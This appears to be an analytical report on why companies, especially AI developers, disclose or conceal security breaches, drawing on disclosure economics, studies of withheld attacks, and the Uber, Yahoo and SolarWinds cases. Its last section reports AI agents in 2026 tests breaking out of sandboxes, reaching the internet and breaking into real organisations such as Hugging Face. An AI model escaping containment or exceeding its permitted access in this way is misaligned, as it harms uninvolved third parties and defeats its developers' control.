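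However, *L* need not be larger than *D*. If the news comes out years later, the stolen technology may be obsolete and the public may not care. Whenever *L* + *F* is smaller than *D*, the developer loses less by staying silent, even if exposure is certain. OpenAI may have been in something like this position. The press exposed its 2023 break-in in July 2024, and less than two years later OpenAI raised $122 billion. The exposure may still have hurt OpenAI, but it clearly didn't cut off its access to capital. But if investors cared so little in 2024, they might have cared just as little in 2023, in which case OpenAI gained hardly anything by staying silent.

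A company's own choices can also change *p*. If 500 employees know about a breach, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of telling a reporter in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. Telling the whole staff, as OpenAI did, may therefore make later exposure much more likely. Outsiders affect *p* too. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal data with less than twelve hours of work by AI agents, and a developer has little control over when such a firm publishes its findings.

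Executives who expect news to leak have good reason to release it themselves. OpenAI announced its IPO filing because it expected a leak, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. *D* was also small, because a planned share sale is not shameful news.

*D* depends on who is told, so a company might sensibly keep a breach from the public and still report it to the police. The formula misses this because it treats disclosure as a single act. It also leaves out harm to others, which affects the company's choice only if a court, a law or an angry customer makes the company pay for that harm.

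### Why the market does not force the truth out

Investors might solve this problem by assuming the worst about any company that keeps quiet. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show when that works.

In a simple example, four developers have each received the results of a security audit. Investors know that all four have results but have not seen them. If the results were public, the companies would be worth 100, 75, 50 and 25. While all four keep quiet, investors value each at the average, 62.5. The best company then publishes, which raises its value to 100. That lowers the average for the other three to 50, so the company worth 75 publishes too. The average for the last two falls to 37.5, and the company worth 50 publishes. Investors can then infer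 that the remaining company is worth 25, even though it has published nothing.

This works only if publishing is cheap, companies can't fake their results, and everyone knows that each company has results to publish. Anthropic's prospectus met the last condition, because it contained blank spaces for revenue up to 30 September and readers knew that the quarter had ended. Some of them accused Anthropic of hiding bad results. The accusation was weak because, as thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* argues, the company had had only 26 days to prepare full quarterly results to the standard of a prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that a company wanting to delay the figures could have left out the blanks. Anthropic filled in the revenue on 2 November, but securities rules would soon have required the newer accounts anyway, so investors' suspicion doesn't fully explain the update.

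People outside a company don't know whether it has a breach to report, and a company that has found no intruder can't easily prove that. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that in this situation, companies with bad news can hide among companies with no news.

Suppose one of ten similar developers has detected a breach that would lower its value by $200 million if investors knew. The other nine have detected nothing. Investors know that about one developer in ten is hiding a breach but not which one, so they value each one at $20 million less. The breached company saves $180 million by staying silent, and the other nine lose $20 million each. The nine would like to prove that they are hiding nothing, but a developer hiding a breach could also claim to have looked and found nothing.

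Dye's model also covers companies whose news may be good or bad. Let *k* be the chance that a company has news, and suppose that the news, if any, puts its value anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability. The company publishes only if its value is above a threshold *t*, the point at which investors would pay the same for it whether it spoke or not. Setting the two prices equal gives

*t* = 100 × √(1 − *k*) / (1 + √(1 − *k*))

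If investors think there is an even chance (*k* = 0.5) that the company has news, it hides anything that puts its value below about 41. The threshold falls to about 24 at *k* = 0.9 and to zero at *k* = 1, as Grossman and Milgrom found. Investors therefore learn more from silence when they are confident that the company would have noticed a break-in. A developer with poor detection can hide a breach more easily because people will readily believe that it saw nothing.

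Standard warnings to investors don't help much either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus mentions hackers, state-sponsored spies and people who might apply for jobs there under false identities. These are real dangers, but a company could print the same warning whether or not it had ever been breached.

### The manager's own interest

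Individual people in a company decide whether to disclose a breach. An executive who announces one may lose a bonus or a job within weeks, but if the breach is kept quiet and comes out three years later, that executive may be working somewhere else.

In the example with a *D* of 100, suppose that the executive's personal losses are proportional to the company's, and that she has an even chance of leaving before any exposure and so escaping the consequences. Even if exposure is certain, her expected loss from silence is then the equivalent of 75.5, against 100 from disclosure. With these numbers, disclosure is never the better choice for her, however likely discovery is, although it is better for the company whenever *p* exceeds 0.66.

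Shares can widen this gap. Most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing must wait up to 180 days after it to sell, and the co-founders and largest holders must wait up to 365 days, with some exceptions. The press did not report OpenAI's 2023 break-in until about fifteen months after the staff meeting. If Anthropic kept a breach quiet for that long after listing, all of these restrictions would expire before the news came out. Insider-trading law is a real deterrent because it forbids people to sell on important information that the public lacks, but enforcing it requires someone to find out about the breach and show that the seller knew.

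A developer's leaders don't all have the same incentives. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders can't outvote them after a bad announcement. They can therefore be candid with less risk to themselves than a hired head of security. A newly hired executive may find it easier to disclose an old breach, since someone else was in charge when it happened.

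Lower down in the company, an engineer who left a security hole open also has a reason to describe it as small, and so does the engineer's manager. Executives may therefore hear a milder account, and those who decide not to disclose the breach may honestly believe that little happened. Staff who do speak up may not change anything. According to NDTV, some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns with the company's leaders came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

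### What pushes towards openness

If a customer's contract requires a developer to report breaches, hiding one also breaks the contract, which adds to *L*. Large customers can insist on such terms, and Anthropic fears they may demand extra protections, which could well include breach reporting. But a clause that covers only the customer's own data would not have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, if the hacker really took only the company's technical secrets.

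Candour can also earn trust. Cathedral was testing Anthropic's systems under a programme that pays outsiders to look for flaws. When the story broke, Anthropic could reply that its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. A company that answers quickly and in detail looks more competent than one that seems surprised. But Anthropic had known for about three weeks by then, and the coverage gives no sign that it had told the public. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules.

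Customers can't see the breaches that other developers hide, so a developer that voluntarily reports its own looks worse than a silent rival with the same problems and may lose business to that rival. If every developer reported its breaches, one more report would hardly stand out.

Developers do volunteer some incidents. In its prospectus, Anthropic described catching a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI publicised the distillation campaign it linked to people connected with Moonshot AI. In both cases the company caught outsiders misusing its product, which makes it look vigilant. These disclosures are weak evidence that either company would admit to the theft of its own secrets.

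The need for government help may be a better reason to report a breach. No developer can match a foreign intelligence service alone, and OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that protecting the company's technology is "a matter of national importance". A company that wants the government to share intelligence or pursue thieves makes a stronger case if it reports the thefts it knows about. It can report them privately, but the news could still become public because officials sometimes talk to reporters, as one did about Cathedral's findings.

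## What do hidden breaches at other companies show?

Companies in other industries have kept breaches secret, and some of the breaches that outsiders later exposed did real damage. Researchers have tried to measure how common this secrecy is and how much damage it does, but they can only study a hidden breach once somebody has found it.

### Share prices after announced and exposed attacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on American stock markets between 2010 and 2015. They combined two databases of incidents, then used company filings and news reports to check the dates. They sorted the attacks into three groups:

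- **Disclosed (143 attacks).** The company announced the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time.
- **Withheld (47 attacks).** The company had known for at least two days without announcing it, and then an outsider discovered it.
- **Immaterial (86 attacks).** An outsider discovered the attack, and the company said that it had done no significant damage, or ignored the reports.

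They then compared each company's shares with the market as a whole, starting one trading day before the news.

| Group | Change after 3 trading days | Change after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls after withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers announce the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. Other measures offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Companies' own estimates of the damage averaged 1.8% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but there are only 32 such estimates across the two groups.

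The result gets stronger with a stricter definition of hiding, one that gives companies more than two days to find out what happened. When companies had known about the attack for more than two weeks before an outsider discovered it, their shares fell by 4.83% on average.

The "immaterial" group is a bigger problem. Outsiders discovered those attacks too, and they differ from the withheld ones largely in that the company called them minor. When the two groups are pooled, the average share price fall is about 0.64% over 30 trading days, slightly less than for disclosed attacks. There are decent reasons to separate them, because companies had no duty to tell investors about trivial attacks and may not have known about some of them. But the researchers removed minor attacks from the withheld group and not from the disclosed one. The data support a narrower claim, that investors reacted worse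 to attacks a company hid and couldn't later dismiss as minor than to a typical announced attack.

The companies that hid attacks were followed by fewer analysts than those that disclosed them (9.9 on average, against 14.1), and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. 9% were in high-tech industries, compared with 22% of the companies that disclosed. That looks mildly encouraging for AI developers, although it may only mean that technology companies detect attacks sooner.

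Companies whose top executives held a lot of stock relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies, and the attacks they withheld were more severe than the ones they disclosed. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade beforehand where state law clearly required them to report.

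### How suspicious investors have to be

The 2018 paper also estimates when managers choose to disclose. It uses Dye's model, in which companies with bad news hide among companies with none. Let *π* be the probability, in investors' minds, that a silent company is hiding an attack, and let *H* be the average loss from a hidden attack. Investors then mark a silent company down by *πH*. A manager announces an attack that would cost less than this and hides one that would cost more. At the threshold *T*, the two costs are equal:

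*T* = *πH*, so *π* = *T*/*H*

For *H*, the researchers used the 3.56% fall after withheld attacks. They couldn't observe *T*, so they assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and *T*. *T* is then twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%, and *π* is 1.44/3.56, or about 40%. This means that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of an attack.

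Nobody surveyed managers or investors, and the estimate varies widely with the method. It is 45% using three-day returns and 69% using the companies' own damage estimates. Without assuming that losses are evenly spread, Amir and colleagues can say only that it is at least 20%, and that minimum depends on an average disclosed loss that may really be zero. Their model also assumes that outsiders never discover a hidden attack, although outsiders discovered every withheld attack in the sample. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that discovery is rare.

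The general conclusion is more believable than the 40% figure. Investors normally have little reason to suspect a breach at any particular company, so a manager who cares about the share price will usually prefer not to disclose one.

### Do investors punish the hiding itself?

A company deciding whether to stay silent would want to know how much exposure adds to the cost of the breach. The gap between 0.72% and 3.56% doesn't measure this, because the withheld attacks were probably worse to begin with.

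Amir and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effects. Among 38 companies that had put a dollar figure on the damage, hiding an attack was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percentage points over three days. The evidence for that was borderline, and the effect was no longer statistically significant over 30 days.

The second method used state reporting laws, which might push a company to disclose without making the attack any worse. Companies incorporated in states with strict laws withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. With this method, the estimated effect of hiding on the share price was positive over three days and negative, but insignificant, over 30. The researchers conclude that hiding does not in itself lower the share price, so investors may be reacting to the damage rather than the silence. But the estimate changes sign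 between the two periods, so it is weak evidence. State breach laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so the method may not measure legal pressure very well.

Earlier studies disagree about how much breaches lower share prices. Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004) found a significant drop. Campbell and colleagues (2003) and Kannan and colleagues (2007) found generally insignificant effects, and Gordon and colleagues (2011) found that the effect had shrunk over time. Most of this work relied on breaches that companies had announced, so it would have missed any differences in how markets react to hidden ones. Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that returns drop and selling increases when a company first discloses a hack, but that the reaction is short-lived. If announced breaches usually lower share prices so little, a company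 that stays silent to protect its share price may be overestimating the danger of disclosure.

Google fared worse. In March 2018 it discovered a software flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of nearly 500,000 users. It kept quiet because it feared regulators and damage to its reputation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Carrier Management (2022). After the report came out that October, the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than $50 billion, according to Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Spurns Google Bid to Avoid Shareholder Lawsuit* (2022). Technology shares fell sharply that week, so the flaw doesn't explain the whole drop. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 an appeals court found a "strong inference" that Alphabet's leaders had known about the problem and intentionally concealed it. Google settled the case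 in 2024 for $350 million, even though there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

### The breaches nobody has exposed

The count of 47 withheld attacks includes only those that outsiders discovered. If these are a fraction *q* of all withheld attacks, the true number is 47/*q*, but nobody knows *q*.

| If outsiders discover | Withheld attacks in total | Share of withheld and disclosed attacks that companies withheld |
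|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 40% |
| 10% | 470 | 77% |
| 5% | 940 | 87% |

The same data are therefore consistent with companies disclosing most serious attacks or hiding nearly all of them. The three researchers acknowledge in their plain-language summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), that the extent of withholding is "unobservable". They note that public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in a period when Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual report on breaches, counted more than 20,000 in the American private sector. The gap is weak evidence of withholding, because most private-sector companies aren't listed and many breaches are trivial.

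The average cost of a hidden attack is equally uncertain, and an estimate based on exposed attacks could be too high or too low. Large thefts of customer data may be more likely to surface, which would make the exposed attacks costlier on average than the ones still hidden. But a skilled spy who takes something valuable and never uses it in public may do more damage than any attack in the sample.

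Amir and colleagues tried to correct their results using Verizon's reports, which count breaches but mostly don't name the victims. Public sources had identified about 38% of the breaches in the information industry, roughly eight times the average rate. The correction barely changed the results. However, Verizon's reports include only breaches that someone detected and passed on, so the correction can't account for breaches that stayed inside the company.

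Surveys of staff can reveal concealed breaches that never became public. The security company Bitdefender surveyed more than 400 IT and security workers for its *2023 Cybersecurity Assessment*. About 42% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and 30% said they had kept a breach confidential. In Bitdefender's 2025 survey, 58% said they had been told to do this. These surveys are the most direct evidence that concealment is common, but they come from a company that sells security products, and the answers don't establish how serious the breaches were or whether the law required a report. Several respondents could also be describing the same breach.

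### Uber in 2016

Documents and testimony from a criminal trial make Uber the best-recorded case. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, found access keys in the code stored there, and used them to download unencrypted data from the company's cloud storage. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), says the hackers took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* says they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

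The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how companies treat consumers, was already investigating Uber over a very similar 2014 breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. He and his team knew that news of a second breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions".

Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored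 data was encrypted.

The breach became public because Uber changed its chief executive. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over in late 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach, about a year after it happened. As a newcomer, he had less to lose from the announcement than Kalanick would have.

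The FTC scrapped its draft settlement with Uber and wrote a tougher one. Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime that someone else committed. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025).

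On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether silence without such a duty can be obstruction. Both sides accepted that Uber had a duty, and the judges had no reasonable doubt that the jury would have convicted him for causing Uber to break it. Sullivan also argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. The judges rejected that argument. They upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing in November.

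In March 2026, Sullivan asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the trial judge should have told the jury to look for a specific link between his conduct and the FTC's inquiry. The justices were scheduled to consider his petition at their conference of 25 June, according to the docket of *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

Security chiefs elsewhere could take the conviction as a warning that hiding a breach can be a crime. But prosecutors had more evidence than the failure to report. They could also point to a payment, a false contract and false statements to an agency that was already asking questions. Nothing like this has emerged about OpenAI's 2023 break-in, and an executive who just decides not to report a breach leaves much less evidence.

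### Yahoo in 2014

Within days of a break-in at Yahoo in December 2014, the company's security team knew that Russian hackers had stolen usernames, encrypted passwords and other details for hundreds of millions of accounts, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The team called this data the "crown jewels". Senior managers and lawyers received reports of the theft, but Yahoo did not tell the public until September 2016. Two months earlier, it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon for $4.83 billion, and had denied in the sale agreement that it knew of any significant breach.

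Yahoo's shares fell by about 3% the day after the announcement, which cut its market value by nearly $1.3 billion. Verizon then negotiated $350 million off the price. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo, by then called Altaba, $35 million for misleading investors, because its filings had described a breach as a possibility after one had already happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) cites the case as an example of this kind of misleading disclosure.

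The price cut was ten times the SEC's fine, but it does not measure how much Yahoo lost by hiding the breach. In December 2016 Yahoo disclosed a separate theft from 2013, which it then believed had affected more than a billion accounts. Verizon would presumably have wanted a discount for both breaches even if Yahoo had been open about them, and nobody knows how much Yahoo would have lost by announcing the first one it disclosed back in 2014.

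Yahoo's managers did pay something. The board denied the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, her 2016 bonus, and the general counsel resigned.

### The SolarWinds cases

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a company whose programs help organisations run their networks. Thousands of customers installed the updates. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies whose systems the attackers had breached, which it accused of playing down the breaches.

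| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions |
| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioning some stolen emails but not at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Describing intrusions only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Leaving out what kind of code the attackers took and how many encrypted credentials they reached |

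None of the four companies admitted or denied the findings. The Mimecast case is the most relevant to AI developers, because the stolen material included the company's own source code. Mimecast had told the public about the attack, but the SEC said the company had left out how bad it was. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented from the settlements, arguing that the agency was demanding details that investors didn't need.

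The SEC had less success against SolarWinds, which contested its charges in court. The agency sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after learning of it. The main claim that survived was about a security statement SolarWinds had posted on its website before the attack. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

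Three of the four settlements were for about $1 million, the same as the hypothetical penalty in the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to disclose a breach. Penalties of this size are unlikely to change the decision of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a personal lawsuit like the one against Brown might worry its security chief much more.

### What carries over to AI developers

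Most of this evidence is about customer data. Of the 276 attacks in the 2018 study, 206 exposed confidential information such as passwords, bank details or medical records. Amir and colleagues put thefts of intellectual property in the same category as attacks that take a service offline, so there is no separate figure for stolen research.

Stolen customer data also tends to come to light, because thieves use it for fraud, customers notice, and the fraud can be traced back to the company. The hackers who stole millions of encrypted passwords from LinkedIn published them to get help cracking them, and LinkedIn then confirmed the breach. Someone who steals a training method has no such reason to publish it, and the theft won't lead to fraudulent charges that customers would notice. An AI developer that loses research secrets is therefore probably less likely to be exposed than the companies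 in these studies were, which makes silence more tempting.

Share prices are of limited help too. OpenAI has no public share price and does not file the regular reports that got Yahoo and Unisys into trouble. Anthropic has only just listed its shares, and it is worth far more than the typical company in the study, where half of the companies that withheld attacks were worth less than $6 billion. There is no good reason to think that the 3.56% figure holds at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, where it would equal $53 billion.

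The Yahoo sale may be a better guide for a private developer. Verizon, as a single large buyer, could ask questions, demand written assurances and renegotiate when those assurances turned out to be false. Investors putting billions into OpenAI can do the same if they think to ask about stolen research as well as customer data.

The only large study that covers AI companies' filings adds little about concealed intrusions. Allmendinger and colleagues started with 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had harmed someone, and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors before and after. In half the cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings.

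Those figures don't measure how often companies hide incidents. The incidents came from public databases that rely on media coverage, so the public could already know about them. A harm that is serious for its victims may also be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. The study looks at harm done *by* AI systems, and most of that harm is unrelated to break-ins at the developer. It does support the suspicion that risk warnings reveal little. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Because the study covers only companies that file with the SEC, it leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

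## How have AI developers disclosed breaches since 2023?

In 2026, several AI developers publicly disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents within about a week of learning of them. They were less forthcoming about human break-ins to their own systems. When outside researchers got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that year, the public learned of it from the researchers and a newspaper.

The tables below count the days from when the developer knew of a breach. "Unknown" means that the coverage gives no date.

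### Intrusions into developers

| Case | Breach | Developer knew | Told affected parties | Told authorities | Public learned | First to publish | Days from knowing to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter phishing of OpenAI staff (failed) | 2024, date unknown | Unknown | Targeted staff, date unknown | Unknown | 9 October 2024 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Hacktron's entry to OpenAI | 25 July 2026 | About 25 July | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September 2026 | Hacktron | About 55 |
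| Recording device at OpenAI (alleged) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Justice Department and OpenAI | Unknown |
| Cathedral's entry to Anthropic | By early October 2026 | Early October | Unknown | By 26 October | 26 October 2026 | The Washington Post | About 20 |
| Second Fireworks AI breach | 24 October 2026 | 24 October | From 2 November | Date unknown | 9 November 2026 | Fireworks | 16 |

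OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the failed SweetSpecter attack. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI's staff malicious software that could have copied their data. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox. A failed attack is easy to admit to, so the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do after a successful one. It could still be a sign that OpenAI had become more open, since the company published it three months after the press exposed the 2023 break-in.

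In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme. They reached several employees' accounts and the company's internal code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, they say they stopped there without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. They had spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

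Hacktron got further than the 2023 hacker, who reportedly reached only a staff forum. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see details of many sensitive projects. According to NDTV, OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

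The public heard nothing about this for 55 days, until Hacktron posted about it. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had invited the researchers to look, that they did no damage, and that companies don't normally announce every flaw such a programme finds. The entry may not even count as an intrusion, since the researchers had permission to test. Still, OpenAI publicly admitted to break-ins by its own agents on 21 July, just before Hacktron got in, and again in early August, just after, so it was evidently able to publish quickly that summer when it chose to.

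Similarly, The Washington Post reported the start-up Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems about three weeks after Cathedral told the company. Anthropic had informed federal officials by then, according to Infobae. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the systems Cathedral reached held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It is unknown whether Anthropic told those people.

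Anthropic also had a practical reason to wait. Cathedral had got in through business software that many other companies use, and an early announcement might have pointed criminals to the flaws. Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, Инк reports. The suppliers' names are still secret. Outsiders don't know when the last supplier finished, so they can't tell how much of the three-week wait the fixes explain. The wait also covered the run-up to Anthropic's share prospectus.

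Both entries became public through start-ups that sell security and stand to gain from the attention. Infobae calls an alarming report Cathedral's best brochure. This incentive is a reason to discount some of what Cathedral says about the danger, although Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed its findings for the Post and thought they were serious. The incentive also makes this kind of entry much more likely to be discovered than a spy's.

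The courts revealed two other cases, both involving insiders. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, arrested in March 2024, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI on behalf of China. On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also looked up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these charges. OpenAI confirmed that it had found a device, but the date it did so is unknown. Keeping quiet before an arrest would be sensible anyway, since an announcement would warn the suspect.

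Fireworks is the only company in the table to announce a successful outside attack itself. It is also the only one whose customers had to replace keys and check their own systems. Fireworks had little prospect of keeping the second breach secret, because it had more than 10,000 customers and had already contacted some of them privately. It had disclosed the earlier October breach soon after it happened. However, according to Claims Journal, it did not confirm until 9 November that the first intruders had reached account and billing information.

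No leading developer in this table volunteered that a hostile outsider had got into its systems. Perhaps none did, but Hacktron and Cathedral got in within days using AI tools that other attackers could also use, so it would be a little surprising if nobody else had got in.

### Break-ins by developers' own agents

| Case | Breach | Developer knew | Told affected parties | Told authorities | Public learned | First to publish | Days from knowing to public |
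|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Victim found the attack itself | Unknown | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 |
| Anthropic: Irregular's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | 6 |
| OpenAI: Irregular's tests | May 2026 | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | OpenAI | About 7 |
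| Meta: Irregular's tests | May 2026 | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 August | Meta or The Information | About 7 |
| Google: Irregular's tests | May 2026 | Late July | Date unknown | Date unknown | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | About 50 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: UK government tests | 25–28 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A government body ran the tests | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Unknown |
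| OpenAI: US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 September | OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal (unconfirmed) | June 2026 | August | 10 September | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown AI models had attacked it, before OpenAI knew what its models had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise until then that their models had broken out, which was the second time this had happened. OpenAI's technical report says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

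One day is very fast, but OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Hugging Face was already investigating, and the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack had probably left plenty of traces. But Hugging Face did not yet know whose models they were, and OpenAI could have stayed silent in the hope that Hugging Face would never find out. OpenAI later disclosed well beyond the minimum, publishing *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released the results of its own investigation the same day.

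OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. These were cybersecurity exercises in which a model tries to break into a made-up company, and many of them ran on systems belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers. The models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives these dates:

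- **23 July.** Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber tests when it saw signs that models had reached the internet.
- **24 July.** It had identified three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations.
- **27 July.** It notified Irregular and contacted the three victims.
- **30 July.** It published its account.

The worst of the three incidents exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a malicious program published by a model ran on 15 real systems. Two of the victims told Anthropic they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the incidents, WTOP reported.

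This is the clearest case of a developer revealing a break-in that nobody outside had detected. It is strong evidence that at least one developer will sometimes do so voluntarily. However, Anthropic published its post nine days after OpenAI had admitted to something that looked worse. In the post, Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's models had defeated a barrier, whereas its own had gone through a connection left open by mistake. A company can disclose with less embarrassment when a rival has just made a more embarrassing admission, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been as prompt if it had been first.

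The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own findings on 4 August. In tests it ran between 25 and 28 July, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It has no product to sell, and it published seven days after the last run, which is a useful benchmark for how long it takes to investigate and write up such an incident.

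### One fault, four developers

Irregular's tests come close to a natural experiment, because the same fault affected four developers at about the same time. On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that the break-ins disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of one issue, and that it had told the affected developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the developers then disclosed the issue separately. Anthropic's and Google's announcements were 50 days apart.

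Irregular's statement needs one qualification. Anthropic says that it was the one who notified Irregular, on 27 July, and that neither company had known about the open connection until Anthropic's search turned it up. Both accounts can be true if Irregular then looked through its other clients' tests and warned them. In that case, Google heard between 27 and 31 July, and the public learned of its break-ins 49 to 53 days later. (Constantin also dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's own account puts its earliest one in April.)

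OpenAI had published its case by 5 August. According to Zengin Okay (2026), in *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin dış testlerde belirlenen sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı*, one of OpenAI's models mistook a real website for part of the exercise and exploited a basic weakness in it. OpenAI described this incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in one of the company's internal tests. Some later coverage blurs the distinction and gives Irregular a central role in both.

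Meta disclosed a break-in the same week. One of its models had broken into a real company with the same name as the fictitious target. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes Meta as the third developer to disclose such a break-in, but credits details to the technology news site The Information, so it is unclear whether Meta came forward on its own or confirmed what reporters already had.

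Google disclosed last, and only because the press had found out that its model had got into three companies' systems in May. Bloomberg's article, which ran in The Business Times as *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, says Google confirmed the break-ins after a report in The Wall Street Journal, though Constantin credits Bloomberg with the story. Google said it had notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew, but gave no dates for either.

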